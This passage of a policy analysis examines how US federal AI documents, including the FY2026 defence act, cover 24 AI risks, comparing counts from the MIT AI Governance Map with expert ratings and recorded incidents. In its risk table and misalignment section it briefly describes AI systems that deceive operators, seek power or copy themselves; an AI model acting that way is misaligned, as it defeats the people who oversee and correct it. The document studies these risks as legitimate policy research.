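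Looking at failed bills would also help, because they show what members proposed, whether or not it ended up in a defence act. Hung and colleagues included bills in their 684 federal documents, and 415 of the documents (61%) still mention national security. This suggests the defence acts are not the only reason for the military emphasis.

Most of what Congress enacted on AI between 2020 and 2025 directed the defence and intelligence agencies to study the technology, prepare for it and use it. The evidence doesn't yet support a broader conclusion about Congress's priorities, and a count of enacted documents can't measure how much members worried about the dangers.

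### Laws enacted since March 2025

The Emerging Technology Observatory has since added newer laws to the archive, but its updates up to June 2026 do not repeat the tag counts for Congress. Its *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026) describes a new series of analyses about the states.

The largest addition is the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Adding its 37 AI sections to the earlier documents, without counting any other law enacted since March 2025, would raise the defence share to 148 of 184, or 80%. The figure of 37 depends on what counts as an AI provision, and Basumallik and colleagues found "nearly two dozen" in the same act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that AI has its own subtitle,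 one of five in the act's part on cyberspace.

The Emerging Technology Observatory summarised eight of the 37 sections. Five mainly build up the government's capacity to use AI or support the AI industry, for example with research institutes, test environments and a programme for diplomatic posts. One of these, Section 245, requires the Defense Department to store biological data from research it funds so that AI can use them. Two others restrict Chinese AI in the department's systems and American investment abroad. The last concerns the risks of advanced AI. The editors chose the eight to show the act's variety, so these proportions may not hold for all 37.

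The 2026 act seems to contain more demanding provisions than the typical document in the earlier set. Section 1513 orders security standards for AI systems, which Kraus expects to become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Section 1533 requires the department to assess all its major AI systems against a common framework by January 2028. A "requirement" tag could still mislead readers, because Congress set no minimum level of performance and left the standards to the department. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, so a powerful system used by a small team could fall outside the rule.

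Section 1535 comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It creates a steering committee of senior defence officials to plan for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which Kraus describes as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thinking. The committee must propose ways to keep people in charge of decisions and prevent misuse, but it must also plan how the department will adopt the technology. An annotator could reasonably apply the safety tag along with several strategy tags, and the counts would again not show that the section was about advanced AI.

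The committee has few obligations. It must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and it ends at the close of that year. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public record of whether the department had set up the committee by the April 1 deadline.

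## The archive recoded against 24 risks

AGORA's tags do not distinguish a law about engineered pandemics from one about drones that lose their GPS signal. In 2025 the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the MIT AI Risk Repository, joined two CSET analysts to recode the same documents with a list of 24 risks that distinguishes them. A language model did the coding, and the result, the MIT AI Governance Map, now covers more than 1,000 documents.

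The most detailed counts come from Hung and colleagues, who used the Map's data on 684 US federal documents. They found detailed measures against AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 48 documents, the same number as for privacy and more than the 37 for discrimination. Only 10 had detailed measures against AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

### A list that names catastrophic risks

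The list comes from *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024). They gathered 65 published classifications of AI risk, extracted 1,612 risks from them, and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They started with the existing classification that fitted best and changed it whenever a risk had no place in it.

None of the subdomains has the name "catastrophic", but four of them describe ways in which AI could cause mass death or comparable damage.

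| Risk subdomain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | AI systems that act against the goals or values of their designers or users, and may deceive people, seek power or copy themselves |
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems whose abilities, such as hacking, deception or weapons design, make mass harm more likely |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | People who use AI to write malware, to develop or improve weapons, or to cause mass harm with them |
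| Multi-agent risks | AI systems whose interactions lead to conflict, collusion or failures that cascade from one system to the next |

Two more subdomains fit the general sense of systemic risk. One is the concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI. The other, "competitive dynamics", is a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems because they fear falling behind.

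The dangerous capabilities and weapons categories are easy to confuse. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the weapons category requires a person who uses AI as a tool. The dangerous capabilities category also covers harm from misalignment or accidents. They acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Each document on the Map gets a score for all 24 risks, so a bill about AI and pathogens can count under both categories, and adding the two counts would count some documents twice.

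The weapons category also covers harms short of catastrophe. It includes cheaper malware and autonomous weapons as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A document about AI-written computer viruses counts in full, even if the worst harm it describes is a few days of disruption at a company.

Product safety has no category of its own. The nearest is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI systems that don't perform reliably under varying conditions. A law on faulty medical scanners would probably go there, but so would a military programme to make vehicles work in bad weather. AGORA's reliability tag has the same ambiguity.

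### A language model as the coder

Before coding the archive, the team ran a pilot, which it published in October 2025. The team gave six governance documents from several US jurisdictions to five language models and six human reviewers, and compared their answers. It also looked at how consistent the coders were and what each approach cost. CSET reports that the team then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

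Six documents make a small test, especially for rare risks. In the later count, about 1 federal document in 18 mentions misaligned goals. At that rate, there is about a 70% chance that none of six randomly picked documents would mention them. The pilot would then have tested whether the model can tell that the risk is absent, but not whether it recognises the risk when it comes up.

In April 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository published an update covering over 1,000 documents. The team had switched from a five-point scale to the three-point one because it was more reliable, and had rewritten the instructions to make the model less overconfident. A document now scores 2 if it mentions a risk briefly, and 3 only if it includes measures with clear procedures.

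Some documents are hard to place on this scale. Section 1069 of the 2025 defence act, on reviews of biodefence, sets out a procedure with deadlines, but only one phrase in it concerns AI. A 2 for weapons seems right, although a coder who judged the section as a whole could give it a 3. Longer provisions also tend to score higher, since a 3 typically requires at least a paragraph. The score therefore measures detail rather than strictness, so a one-sentence ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons could get a 2, while a page of reporting duties gets a 3.

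*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores a different set of documents on a stricter scale, where a 3 requires provisions with enforcement. Only 2% of its scores were 3s, almost all of them for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. On the Map, about 5% of the scores for the 684 federal documents are 3s (796 of 16,416). Many of these would presumably drop to 2 if the Map's scale required enforcement.

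According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five risks covered by the most documents in the archive are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five covered by the fewest are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. None of the four catastrophic risks is in the top five, and one is in the bottom five.

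The Initiative suggests that the leading risks may be the ones lawmakers already have technical or legal frameworks for. The current snapshot on the *MIT AI Governance Map* website is dated March 23, 2026.

The update also found that governance documents tend to use broad terms such as "AI systems" and "AI models", and that few single out frontier AI or foundation models, the most capable and general kinds. This matters for catastrophic risk because many proposals to reduce it apply only to the most capable models. A document can mention dangerous capabilities without containing anything specific to the developers most likely to create them.

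### The counts for 684 federal documents

Restricting the analysis to federal documents avoids some of the archive's unevenness. The table gives Hung and colleagues' counts for all 24 risks, with shares of the 684 documents. The figures for weapons and fraud may be swapped, for reasons explained at the end of this section.

| Group | Risk | Any mention | Detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 (5.8%) |
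| Catastrophic | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16.4%) | 48 (7.0%) |
| Catastrophic | Misaligned goals | 38 (5.6%) | 10 (1.5%) |
| Catastrophic | Multi-agent risks | 9 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Systemic | Competitive dynamics | 251 (36.7%) | 41 (6.0%) |
| Systemic | Concentration of power | 21 (3.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Other | Security of AI systems | 332 (48.5%) | 73 (10.7%) |
| Other | Governance failure | 267 (39.0%) | 107 (15.6%) |
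| Other | Lack of robustness | 261 (38.2%) | 71 (10.4%) |
| Other | Loss of privacy | 184 (26.9%) | 48 (7.0%) |
| Other | Lack of transparency | 163 (23.8%) | 72 (10.5%) |
| Other | Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 (23.4%) | 62 (9.1%) |
| Other | Disinformation and surveillance | 130 (19.0%) | 50 (7.3%) |
| Other | False or misleading information | 91 (13.3%) | 25 (3.7%) |
| Other | Discrimination | 87 (12.7%) | 37 (5.4%) |
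| Other | Unequal performance across groups | 84 (12.3%) | 32 (4.7%) |
| Other | Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 (12.0%) | 24 (3.5%) |
| Other | Loss of human agency | 64 (9.4%) | 16 (2.3%) |
| Other | Loss of a shared reality | 41 (6.0%) | 12 (1.8%) |
| Other | Toxic content | 38 (5.6%) | 17 (2.5%) |
| Other | Environmental harm | 38 (5.6%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| Other | Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5.3%) | 7 (1.0%) |
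| Other | Devaluation of human work | 16 (2.3%) | 0 |
| Other | AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

On average, a document mentions just under four of the 24 risks and has detailed measures against just over one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would add disruption to jobs and the loss of human agency to the systemic group. Few documents cover either in detail.

### Misuse gets as much detail as privacy

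Privacy comes up in 184 documents and mass harm in 112, but each gets detailed measures in 48. That is 26% of the documents that mention privacy and 43% of those that mention mass harm. One likely reason for the difference is that a bill on almost any use of AI can include a phrase about respecting privacy, while documents rarely mention weapons unless they are partly about them.

Mass harm's lead over discrimination, 48 documents to 37, is less secure because the MIT list splits bias into "discrimination" (unequal treatment of people) and "unequal performance" (systems that work less well for some groups). AGORA's single bias tag would probably apply to both. Thirty-two documents have detailed measures against unequal performance. If at least 12 of them are not among the 37, then at least 49 documents have detailed measures against bias of either kind, more than the 48 for mass harm.

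Combining the four catastrophic risks could also give a higher count. Between 48 and 99 documents (7% to 14%) have detailed measures against at least one of them. The lower figure assumes that the documents on the other three risks are all among the 48 on weapons, and the upper figure assumes that no document covers more than one. By the same reasoning, between 123 and 282 documents (18% to 41%) mention at least one. Weapons and dangerous capabilities overlap so much that the true figures are probably well below the upper limits.

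Detailed measures on robustness appear in 71 documents, more than for any of the catastrophic risks. Many of these documents may be about military equipment, so the count is not good evidence that Congress and the agencies put product safety first.

251 documents were counted as mentioning competitive dynamics, but only 16% of them set out detailed measures. The risk is defined as a race that leads to unsafe systems, but federal documents often bring up competition with China to argue for developing AI faster. A model could easily count these as mentions of the risk because they contain the word "competition", so 251 may be too high.

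Concentration of power is at the other extreme, with 21 mentions and one document with detailed measures. The gap is probably narrower than it looks, because antitrust law, which AGORA leaves out, already limits the power of large companies.

### Misalignment gets little

Misaligned goals come up in 38 federal documents, but they are a much more common subject in the 65 published classifications from which Slattery and colleagues built their list. The next table compares the share of those classifications that mention each risk with the share of federal documents that do.

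| Risk | Published classifications | Federal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 63% | 13% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 27% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Misaligned goals | 48% | 6% |
| Security of AI systems | 37% | 49% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 18% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 37% |

Most shares should be lower for federal documents than for risk classifications, because a classification tries to list many risks and a section of a defence act does not. The average classification mentions eight of the 24 risks, about twice as many as the average federal document. The difference is much larger for misaligned goals, where the federal share is less than an eighth of the share for classifications. The share for dangerous capabilities falls less than one might expect, from 25% to 18%. The comparison is rough, since people coded the classifications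 and a language model coded the laws.

Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more coverage when they match an established area of regulation, and less when they are technically complex or no one is clearly responsible for them. The catastrophic risks fit both parts of this explanation. Governments have long had agencies and laws for weapons, biological threats and computer crime, and a bill can add AI to those agencies' duties. No existing agency has the job of keeping AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals. A legislator who wanted to address that risk would have to decide what developers should do, who should check that they do it, and what counts as failure.

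The count of 38 may also miss some relevant documents, because the MIT list has no single category for loss of control over AI. A provision on systems that copy themselves or deceive their operators could fall under dangerous capabilities, and a requirement for human control over decisions could fall under loss of human agency. The rule that a text must address the risk itself could also lower the count. A bill might require a way to shut a system down without explaining why, and a strict coder would score it as not mentioning misalignment.

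Even so, the choice of categories probably doesn't fully explain the low count. Loss of human agency has detailed measures in only 16 documents. If all of these and all 40 documents on dangerous capabilities were really about loss of control, the total would still be at most 66, and the true number is probably much lower.

### How much national security explains

National security is mentioned in 415 of the documents, and 282 (41%) cover it in detail, while 170 mention health care and 93 mention finance. The Map's national security category covers military operations, defence strategy, foreign affairs and diplomacy. Such documents naturally deal with enemies and their weapons, which could explain why misuse ranks so high.

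An invented example illustrates how much national security documents could affect the results. Suppose 100 of the 112 documents on weapons and mass harm also mention national security. Mass harm would then come up in 24% of the national security documents and 4% of the others. If the collection had half as many national security documents, with the same mix of subjects, the overall share mentioning mass harm would fall from 16% to 13%. Without any of them, it would fall to 4%, and discrimination would very likely overtake it.

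A weakness of this explanation is that a document may mention national security because it is about mass harm. A civilian bill on safety tests for the most capable models would probably mention national security, since a biological attack would threaten it. Excluding that bill as a "national security document" would exclude what the count is meant to find. A better test would exclude only the sections of defence and intelligence acts, which supply most of the AI provisions Congress has enacted, and count the rest.

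National security also can't explain the whole pattern. Most documents in the collection mention it, yet misaligned goals and multi-agent risks hardly appear. Among catastrophic risks, it seems to raise the counts for those that involve a human adversary. It probably also raises the counts for system security and robustness, much as defence acts did for security and reliability in CSET's analysis of Congress.

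Some other risks appear less often alongside national security. For example, only 44% of the documents that mention false or misleading information also mention national security, compared with 61% of all the documents. Hung and colleagues note that some national security documents may be classified, so the federal government may have more rules on AI and weapons than any public archive can include.

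### Errors in the coding

The best-documented error concerns "governance failure", which means rules and oversight that fail to keep up with AI. The category is easy to confuse with governance itself, and almost every document in the archive is about governance. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model did not identify governance failure accurately enough for readers to rely on the category's high ranking.

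The team has since rewritten its instructions, and the scoring rules now exclude plain descriptions of governance structures. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model still finds too much coverage where governance-related language appears. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, broad terms such as "risk management" can be enough to cause this error.

In the federal counts, 107 documents have detailed measures for governance failure, far more than for any other risk. It is safest to disregard that row, which leaves system security (73 documents), transparency (72) and robustness (71) as the leading risks. Those three counts are too close to rank.

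Even a low rate of false mentions can distort the counts for rare risks. Suppose the model wrongly found misaligned goals in 2% of the documents that don't mention them. If 25 documents really mentioned the risk, about 13 false mentions would raise the count to 38. The same error rate would add only about 7 documents to a true count of 325 for system security. The figure of 38 could therefore be about 50% too high, though it could also be too low if the model missed real mentions.

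The counts for the middle-ranking risks are also close, with 41 documents for competitive dynamics, 40 for dangerous capabilities and 37 for discrimination. A few changed scores would reorder them. Coding errors are much less likely to explain the gap between 10 documents for misaligned goals and 48 for weapons.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its findings as indicative. It has tested the method's reliability and uses spot-checks to correct mistakes, but a systematic validation is still under way. The counts do not yet have margins of error, and Hung and colleagues recommend that future studies carry the uncertainty in the classifications through to the final estimates.

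### Failed bills and minor provisions

The federal set includes bills as well as laws, and many of the bills failed. The Map's team had the language model sort the archive's documents into "hard law", which creates binding obligations, and "soft law", such as voluntary guidelines. These labels describe what a text would do if it were in force. The model labeled nearly all the documents hard law, but by the MIT AI Risk Initiative's count, only 43% of those are enacted, 46% are defunct, and the rest are proposals.

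These shares are for the whole archive and may differ for the 684 federal documents, but they are reason enough not to assume that all 48 documents with detailed measures against mass harm are laws. If bills on the most capable AI models fail more often than other bills, coverage of catastrophic risks will shrink more than coverage of other risks when only enacted laws are counted. If most of the 48 are sections of defence acts, which pass every year, it could shrink less. The Map's website lets readers break down the documents with detailed coverage by legislative status and check how much of the coverage of any risk became law.

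Repeated bills may also inflate the counts. Members of Congress often introduce matching bills in the House and the Senate, and reintroduce failed ones after an election. If AGORA records each version separately, one sponsor could add several documents on the same risk.

Every document counts equally. In the federal set, a section of a flood-forecasting act that creates a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, with AI as one possible subject, counts as much as a major executive order. Sections like this add little to the count of mentions because they mention few risks, but they enlarge the total by which every count is divided. If 200 of the 684 documents were provisions of this kind with nothing on weapons, leaving them out would raise the share with detailed measures against mass harm from 7% to 10%. The order of the risks would stay the same if those provisions mentioned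 no other risks either.

Weighting is hard to do well, though, because a researcher could weight laws by length, budget or the number of people affected, and each choice would favour different risks. Equal weights at least make the count easy for others to repeat.

### Two risks under each other's names

The appendix in which Hung and colleagues list their counts also defines each risk, but it swaps two of the definitions. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" (4.2) has the definition of "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" (4.3), and vice versa.

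In the original list by Slattery and colleagues, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. The appendix defines them in that order but swaps their names, so the counts for 4.2 and 4.3 could match either the names or the definitions.

| Risk | If the names are right | If the definitions are right |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 mentions, 48 detailed | 160 mentions, 62 detailed |
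| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 mentions, 62 detailed | 112 mentions, 48 detailed |

Someone could easily have matched the counts to the correct names and then pasted in the definitions in their original order, or left the counts with their original numbers and swapped the two names. More seriously, the language model may have received mismatched names and definitions, in which case both counts could be a mixture of fraud and weapons.

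One statistic in the paper is weak evidence that the documents Hung and colleagues count under fraud are really about weapons. Only 20% of them mention finance or insurance, compared with 14% of all 684 documents, which is a surprisingly small difference for a category that includes financial scams. But the category also covers cheating in education and humiliating sexual images, which have little to do with finance, so the statistic doesn't settle the question.

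The earlier version of the *AI Governance Map* also misnumbered environmental harm as 3.2, which belongs to the loss of a shared reality, instead of 6.6, its number in the original list.

Checking individual documents should resolve the matter. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that combines the MIT group's data and shows the governance documents for each risk. A reader could open a document that is plainly about biological weapons and see whether it has a score for weapons or for fraud.

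As long as the model received the right definitions, the comparison with privacy holds under either reading. Mass harm has detailed measures in at least 48 federal documents, level with privacy, and in 62 if the definitions are right, which would put it clearly ahead. It would still have fewer mentions than privacy, 160 against 184. Its lead over discrimination would also be harder to overturn, since bias would overtake it only if at least 26 of the 32 documents on unequal performance were not already counted under discrimination. The number of documents with detailed measures against at least one catastrophic risk would rise to between 62 and 113, or 9% to 17%. Fraud would fall from 62 documents with detailed measures to 48.

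## Federal coverage compared with expert judgement and recorded incidents

Only 10 federal documents set out detailed measures against misaligned AI systems. Whether that is too few depends on how much attention the risk deserves, which document counts don't measure. A survey of experts and a database of past AI incidents can be compared with the counts because each uses a version of the same MIT list of risks. Federal documents mostly give catastrophic risk too little attention when judged by the experts' ratings, but too much when judged by the recorded incidents.

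### How the experts rated the risks

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, which repeats a survey and shows participants the panel's anonymous answers between rounds. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They gave their first ratings in September, with optional reasons. In October and again in November, they saw the whole panel's ratings and unsigned comments and could change their own ratings, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

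To rate severity, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or an intangible harm of similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

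The experts did the exercise for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

The next table compares the answers with the share of the 684 federal documents that mention each risk, as counted by Hung and colleagues.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Federal documents | Federal rank of 24 |
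|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 18% | 9 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 16% | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 37% | 4 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 3% | 21 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 13% | 11 |
| Misaligned goals | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% | 6% | 17 (tied) |
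| Loss of privacy | 3.44 or less | over 5% | 5–10% | 27% | 5 |
| Discrimination | 3.44 or less | over 5% | 5–10% | 13% | 12 |
| Lack of robustness | 3.44 or less | over 5% | 5–10% | 38% | 3 |

The two rankings differ most on concentration of power, which is fourth for severity and 21st for federal mentions. Misaligned goals also rank far lower in the documents than their 17% chance of catastrophe would suggest. Robustness and privacy are mentioned often, but neither is among the experts' five most severe risks. Competitive dynamics seems to rank similarly on both, although some of its mentions may only be about competing with China. Weapons would move up to seventh if the federal counts for weapons and fraud are swapped.

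### How much weight the ratings can bear

The order of the top five means little, because their mean severities differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The estimates of catastrophe are further apart but still uncertain. Even the 95% intervals for false information (8.9% to 18.1%) and dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlap.

The ratings also vary much less than the federal counts. The experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, so their highest estimate is at most a little over four times their lowest, while federal documents mention system security 37 times as often as multi-agent risks. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from lawmakers concentrating on a few subjects when the experts were worried about nearly all of the risks.

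Each expert rated severity only for the subjects they knew, so different people rated different risks. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 125 in misaligned goals and 34 in environmental harm. People who specialise in a risk may well worry about it more than others do, and some specialisms may attract more worried people than others.

A separate question avoids this problem because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and concentration of power came second, with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth, while competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five. The evidence for a gap between expert concern and federal attention is therefore strongest for concentration of power, where the gap appears whichever question is used.

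The experts' probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. They cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one set its threshold at 800 million deaths. The ranking of risks would still hold if the experts exaggerated them all equally, but it might not if they exaggerated most where there is no history to check against. The experts did disagree more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power than about risks with a record, such as cybercrime.

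Severity alone doesn't determine how much law a risk needs. Governments may be unable to reduce a severe risk, or it may be someone else's responsibility. The surveyed experts gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a high share of the responsibility for most risks, so they considered law relevant. They also expected mitigations to lower the chance of catastrophe, by 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons, 8 for misaligned goals and 7 for concentration of power.

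These reductions may be a better guide than severity to where new rules would be useful, and they make the low count for misaligned goals harder to justify. The experts expected mitigations to reduce the risk from misaligned goals almost as much as the risk from weapons, yet 48 federal documents have detailed measures against weapons and only 10 have them against misaligned goals. The comparison is rough, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall, and the survey did not cover which measures would work.

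### Turning sector ratings into a gap score

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Hung and colleagues compared these ratings with how often federal documents mention the same sectors. For each pair of a risk and a sector, they calculated a score:

Gap = (v − 1) ÷ 4 − s

Here v is the experts' median rating, and the first term rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The second term, s, is the fraction of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. A positive gap means the sector gets less attention than its rating suggests.

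For example, the experts rated finance and insurance 5 for vulnerability to fraud, which rescales to (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. The sector is mentioned in 20% of the documents on fraud, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, out of a possible 1. Because of the possible swap, the 20% may instead describe documents on weapons. The gap for fraud would probably still be large, since finance appears in under 30% of the documents on each of the seven broad groups of risks.

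Hung and colleagues combine each sector's 24 gaps into one score by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps. With only two risks, for example, gaps of 0.4 and 0.4 give a score of 0.4, while gaps of 0.8 and 0 give 0.57. Squaring also removes the minus signs, so the score measures mismatch in either direction. A sector with gaps of −0.4 and −0.4 would also score 0.4, even though it gets more attention than its ratings suggest.

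A second score takes account of detail:

Gap = (v − 1) ÷ 4 − √(s × d)

The new term, d, is based on depth, which is the fraction of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that also cover them in detail. Hung and colleagues set d = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth, so that a passing mention still counts. If no document on fraud in finance went into detail, d would be 0.1 and the gap would rise from 0.80 to 0.86.

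Adding depth can also shrink a gap. If 40% of those documents went into detail, d would be 0.46 and the gap would fall to 0.70, because the square root of 0.20 × 0.46 is about 0.30, which is more than the original share of 0.20. For a sector that most documents mention, the same depth widens the gap. With a rating of 5 and a share of 80%, the gap would grow from 0.20 to 0.39. This helps explain why the information and national security sectors look worse on the second score than on the first.

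Finance has the largest gap on the first score. On the second, finance and health care have the two largest.

### What the gap scores can show

Most of the gaps are positive because of how they are calculated. If the experts had rated all 14 sectors 3, or moderately vulnerable, to some risk, each rating would rescale to 0.5. Every sector would then have to appear in half the documents on that risk to bring its gap to zero, so the average document would have to mention seven sectors. By Hung and colleagues' counts, the average document in the collection mentions just under four. For a sector rated 5, the gap closes only if every document on the risk mentions that sector, even though a law about fraud in nursing homes, for example, would not need to mention banks.

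More fundamentally, a rating and a share measure different things. A rating of "extremely vulnerable" isn't equivalent to 100% of documents, and rescaling the ratings differently would give different gaps. The ranking on the second score depends more on the ratings than on coverage. When Hung and colleagues lowered the minimum value of d from 0.1 to 0.05, national security took health care's place. Federal documents mention national security more than any other sector, and 68% of those mentions come with detail. Since such a heavily covered sector can have one of the largest gaps, a high score is weak evidence of neglect.

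Ranks can be compared without putting the two measures on one scale. The experts put finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, but it is tenth of 14 by number of federal documents. Health care is among the four most vulnerable and seventh by documents. On this cruder test, the result for finance holds up reasonably well, but the result for health care looks much weaker.

Even for finance, other laws may cover what AI-specific documents do not. Banks and hospitals are among the most heavily regulated institutions in the country, largely under general law that AGORA leaves out. Hung and colleagues argue that the gaps still deserve scrutiny because older rules may not fully address opaque decisions or manipulation by algorithms. The many defence provisions in the collection probably also lower the share for finance.

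Some of the 24 gaps are also based on very few documents. Only nine documents mention multi-agent risks, so one more about banks would change finance's share by about 11 percentage points. None mentions AI welfare, so each sector's full rating for that risk counts as a gap. Leaving AI welfare out changes the order of a few sectors, but finance still ranks first on the first score.

The scores compare sectors within a risk, which is their main limitation for catastrophic risks. If all nine documents on multi-agent risks mentioned finance, finance would have no gap on the first score, even though 675 of the 684 documents don't cover those risks. A low score therefore can't show that a risk gets enough attention.

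Hung and colleagues say the scores capture only "a relative mismatch between expert-perceived risk and federal documentary attention" and do not demonstrate a failure of regulation. They advise reading the scores as a ranking of sectors, not as estimates of the size of any gap. They add that extensive coverage doesn't guarantee effective governance.

### What has already gone wrong

The AI Incident Database provides a measure that does not depend on predictions. Its website gives counts for 988 incidents, each assigned to one risk in an earlier, 23-risk version of the MIT list. A federal document can mention several risks, so the fairest comparison is between each risk's share of incidents and its share of all 2,628 mentions in the federal documents.

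| Risk | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of federal mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of robustness | 253 | 26% | 10% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 193 | 20% | 6% |
| Discrimination | 115 | 12% | 3% |
| False or misleading information | 105 | 11% | 3% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 84 | 9% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy and security of AI systems | 76 | 8% | 20% |
| Misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities | 8 or fewer | under 1% | 6% |
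| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 6 | under 1% | 4% |

The last two rows come from subtraction. For example, the database lists 283 incidents of malicious use, of which 277 are fraud or disinformation, leaving six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

Federal documents give weapons about seven times as much attention as recorded incidents would justify, and discrimination less than a third as much. Someone who wants lawmakers to concentrate on harms that people already suffer could cite these figures, and someone worried about catastrophes could cite the expert survey.

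However, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, according to a presentation on NIST's website. Reporting is voluntary, as the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* points out, so the database will contain more of what journalists and volunteers notice. Journalists are more likely to cover a convincing deepfake of a celebrity than a bank's slightly unfair credit model. The mix of incidents also changes over time. Fraud's share rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share for robustness fell, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository.

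Gradual harms hardly appear among recorded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which analyses the same database, shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. That group includes concentration of power, the risk on which the experts and the federal documents differ most. A market can become more concentrated for a decade without any specific event to report.

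Sorting the incidents also introduces some error. A language model assigns each incident to only one category, so malware that empties people's bank accounts has to be classed as either a cyberattack or a fraud. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which eight models and two human reviewers classified 10 incidents. On the detailed list of risks, the best models agreed with the reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. But the sample had only two incidents from the whole group of malicious uses, too few to show whether a model can reliably recognise the rare ones that involve weapons, and a few mistakes would matter in a count of six.

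### Why the past can't rank future catastrophes

Even a complete and perfectly sorted record would be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened. If the experts are right that weapons and cyberattacks have a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the risk is about 4.6% a year when spread evenly. At the same rate, the previous three years would have had an 87% chance of passing without a catastrophe. A record without catastrophes is therefore likely whether the experts are right or far too pessimistic, so it barely helps to decide between the two.

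Incident counts also don't measure severity. An engineered pandemic that killed a million people and a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund policy would each count as one incident. The systems behind most past incidents were also weaker than those the experts had in mind. If future models can do things that earlier ones couldn't, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, the past frequencies no longer apply.

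The AI Incident Database accepts reports of near misses, which could make it more useful. The MIT AI Risk Repository notes that incident reporting has made aviation, health care and nuclear power safer by revealing recurring risks. If an AI system helped someone partway towards a weapon, the case would be a warning even if nobody was hurt. However, the first signs of a dangerous capability may well come from a developer's own tests, and only 22 of the database's 988 incidents arose before a system was in use.

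Recorded incidents are a reasonable guide to frequent harms such as fraud and faulty products. For rare catastrophes, both incidents and expert judgement are poor measures, but expert judgement is better because experts can take account of what has changed.

False or misleading information is the only risk in the top five for both severity, where experts rated it fifth, and number of recorded incidents, where it is fourth. Yet it ranks 11th in coverage by the federal documents, and only 25 of them have detailed measures against it. The case that it is neglected may be stronger than for any of the catastrophic risks, although libel and consumer-protection law already cover part of the harm.

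## Trackers that sort state and federal bills by topic

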